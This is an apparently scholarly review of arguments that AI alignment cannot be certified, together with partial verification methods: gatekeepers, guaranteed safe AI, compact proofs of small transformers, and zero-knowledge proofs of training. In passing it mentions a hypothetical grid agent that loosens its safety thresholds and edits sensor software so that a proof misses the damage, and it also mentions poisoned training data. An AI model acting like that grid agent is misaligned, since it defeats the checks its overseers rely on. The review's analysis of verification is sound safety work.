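Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast for all systems. The first of the paper's two theorems uses the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, and undecidability for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-completeness part applies to deployed language models, because they have fixed context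 windows and limited precision.

The second theorem is meant to hold even if every NP problem can be solved quickly. Its argument is that a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. This applies to a checker that sees only outputs, but not to one that reads the weights. In Agarwal's main example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input is greater than a number θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A finite set of queries may not settle whether the system is aligned, but θ is its only parameter, so anyone who can read θ can tell.

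An experiment in the paper has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and used interval bounds to try to prove that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. This worked for smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the area, but not for those covering 64 per cent or more. Interval bounds are loose, but Agarwal presents the failure as the gap that the paper's second theorem predicts. The hidden units divide the square into at most 529 pieces on which the output is linear, so a program could settle the question exactly by checking the corners of each piece.

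The title therefore overstates what the theorems prove. A sound and fast checker that rejects some aligned systems can still issue valid certificates for others, and Agarwal accepts that such checkers exist.

### Gatekeepers and general systems

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The programs can carry out any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but must support every approval with finite evidence that a machine can check.

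For a rule such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance. For "eventually answer every request", it cannot confirm every case of either, because a program that has not answered a request yet may still do so, and one that has answered every request so far may ignore the next.

Some safe programs must lack certificates. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook had such a certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the certificate would be false. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for this program, which means the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program has to include the rulebook in its code, so a sound rulebook of n bits cannot certify some safe program of about n bits.

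If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If such a checker existed, a program could run it on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

This paper's title matches its theorem, as long as we pay attention to the word "every". The paper does not claim that deployed agents fail, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the problem occurs mostly in programs built to cause it. Pérez-Acle also points out that a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse. Developers could, for example, limit the programs it must admit to those written in a restricted language.

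*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a broader claim by applying Rice's theorem (1953) to general systems, which it defines as systems that can carry out any computation. The theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. It rules out a single algorithm that verifies all such systems, but any one of them could still have an easy proof. The definition also has little to do with intelligence, because an interpreter for a simple programming language meets it.

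In 2025 Melo and others proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI systems that are finite and always halt, so that a checker could in principle go through every case. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. For example, "this is not a complete run of program P" is true of all finite structures exactly when P never stops. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can verify one fixed finite structure. A developer with one model needs only that, so the paper's title overstates this result too.

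The "dynamic" part of the paper shows that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change. Developers can still require a proof with each change and reject any change without one.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) describes alignment through machine learning as a logical contradiction. Yao argues that we use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules, yet we would need that list to produce the right training examples. But people can often recognise an example without being able to state the rule, and the same argument would show that a network cannot learn to recognise cats.

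Yao also claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if we tolerate some error. The result is meant to apply when the architecture can fit arbitrary yes-or-no answers on a set of inputs and the checker must rule out catastrophe on every input. It would make verification hard in the worst case, but not logically impossible. The paper's definitions use ε for both the share of inputs with unsafe outputs and the size of a change to an input. If the tolerated error is a share of inputs, random testing can establish that it is small.

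### Großmann's case against a solution

The strongest pessimistic conclusion comes from Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which makes three claims.

The first is that alignment has no fixed target. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may help change them. What counts as harmless can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. This may seem harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

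The second claim is that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in open-ended use. Großmann cites the complexity results of Katz, Bergsträßer and colleagues, Agarwal and Yao, and argues that monitoring and training leave gaps too. Making failures very rare may not be enough, because a system that millions of people use will still fail often.

The third is that aligned systems can cause harm together. In one experiment that Großmann describes, organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no such study shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, which weakens the evidence.

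Großmann concludes that AI safety requires continual monitoring and adaptation, and that verifying a property of a model cannot settle it permanently. The second claim matters most for anyone who wants a certificate about a learned objective. Großmann concedes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, but defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases.

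That defence confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee for a deployed model should cover the worst input the model might receive, but the method used to prove it doesn't also have to work on the worst possible model. The theorems about halting, ReLU networks and transformers all concern methods that must work for every member of a large class, including members built to be difficult. They do not rule out a proof for one model that its developers designed to make such a proof possible.

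Ordinary software provides a precedent. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and others completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code is about 8,700 lines of C. Verifying C programs is undecidable in general, but the engineers wrote this one with the proof in mind, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Training gives developers much less control over how a network works inside, so it is unclear how far the precedent extends to neural networks.

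### Guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI by David Dalrymple and others can avoid this problem by leaving the large network unverified. The network could instead propose a plan or a small controller, with a proof that it meets a safety specification in a given model of the world. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it in time roughly proportional to its length. If the network finds no proof, the gatekeeper refuses the plan, which keeps the method sound but makes it incomplete, as the impossibility theorems require.

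Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme aimed at uses such as running electricity grids. The verified controllers in the 2026 competition had a few thousand parameters at most, which is the current scale of proofs that cover a whole state space.

Großmann objects that such guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open environment. In the case of the hypothetical grid agent that loosened its safety thresholds, a proof that a plan prevents outages might use a model of power lines and generators that treats the sensor software as fixed. The proof would then miss the damage from a plan that edits the software. The approach looks most promising for tasks with well-understood physics and few people involved. It also makes the powerful model's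 learned objective less important, provided that the gatekeeper controls everything the model can do.

### Compact proofs

Another line of research starts with networks produced by ordinary training. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and others studied small transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. This is manageable for four numbers with 64 possible values each, which give 16.8 million inputs, but not for prompts of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, which give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

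Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its output, can make the proof shorter. These transformers have a single attention head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies them to the output. A proof can bound how much the smaller numbers affect the head's output, and then show that the model still returns the largest. The compute needed for one family of these proofs grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, whereas running every input takes compute that grows with the fourth power for lists of four numbers, and faster for longer lists.

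Gross and others tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors of up to 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In a larger network, this worst-case total can easily exceed the signal.

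Later that year, Wilson Wu and others applied the method to networks that combine permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound on accuracy. Compact proofs are therefore a good test of whether researchers understand a network, but these tasks are tiny.

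The guarantees are also averages. They have no sampling error because they cover every input, but a guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy on 16.8 million inputs allows about 839,000 mistakes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a proof of training, developers publish commitments, which are short strings that fix the dataset and the model without disclosing them. They then prove that a stated training algorithm, run on that dataset, produced that model.

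Kasra Abbaszadeh and others demonstrated this in 2024 with a system called Kaizen. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, proving each training step took about 15 minutes. However many steps it covered, the proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to verify. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days to prove, and a language model with seven billion parameters is 700 times as large as this classifier.

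Even if this became practical, it would certify only that the developers followed a procedure. Langosco and colleagues could have proved that they rewarded their CoinRun agent only for reaching the coin, and the agent would still have run past the coin. A dishonest developer could also commit to poisoned data, or train many times with different random seeds and keep the most convenient model.

Such proofs are still useful for ruling out undisclosed changes to the data or the reward. They would be much more informative about objectives if a theory could predict what a given training procedure produces. Research by van der Weij and colleagues into which traits training favours is a step towards such a theory.

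### What a proof could show about an objective

A formal proof could establish that a learned utility function is close to a written one on every history in a given set, including histories too rare to appear in any test. Nayebi's Theorems 2 and 3 require this closeness. Such a proof needs an explicit learned utility function, which a trained policy rarely provides, and a written version of the intended one. The proofs about small controllers show that uniform guarantees are possible, but they concern behaviour in a simple model of the world.

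Compact proofs could in principle also support the assumptions that a model has an objective and that its behaviour follows from that objective. If researchers found a part of a network that ranked possible outcomes, they could try to prove that this ranking determines the model's actions. The proofs about finding the largest number similarly link a mechanism to a model's behaviour, but that mechanism is not a goal.

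A proof about a model's weights holds as long as the weights don't change, and a cryptographic commitment to them lets a checker confirm that they haven't. If developers retrain the model, a proof of training can show what they did, but not whether the model's objective stayed the same.

None of these methods supports the assumption that the intended objective is correctly specified. seL4's proof shows that the code matches its specification, but the engineers still had to decide what to specify. For an AI system that acts in the open world, Großmann's first claim suggests that this decision may never be final.
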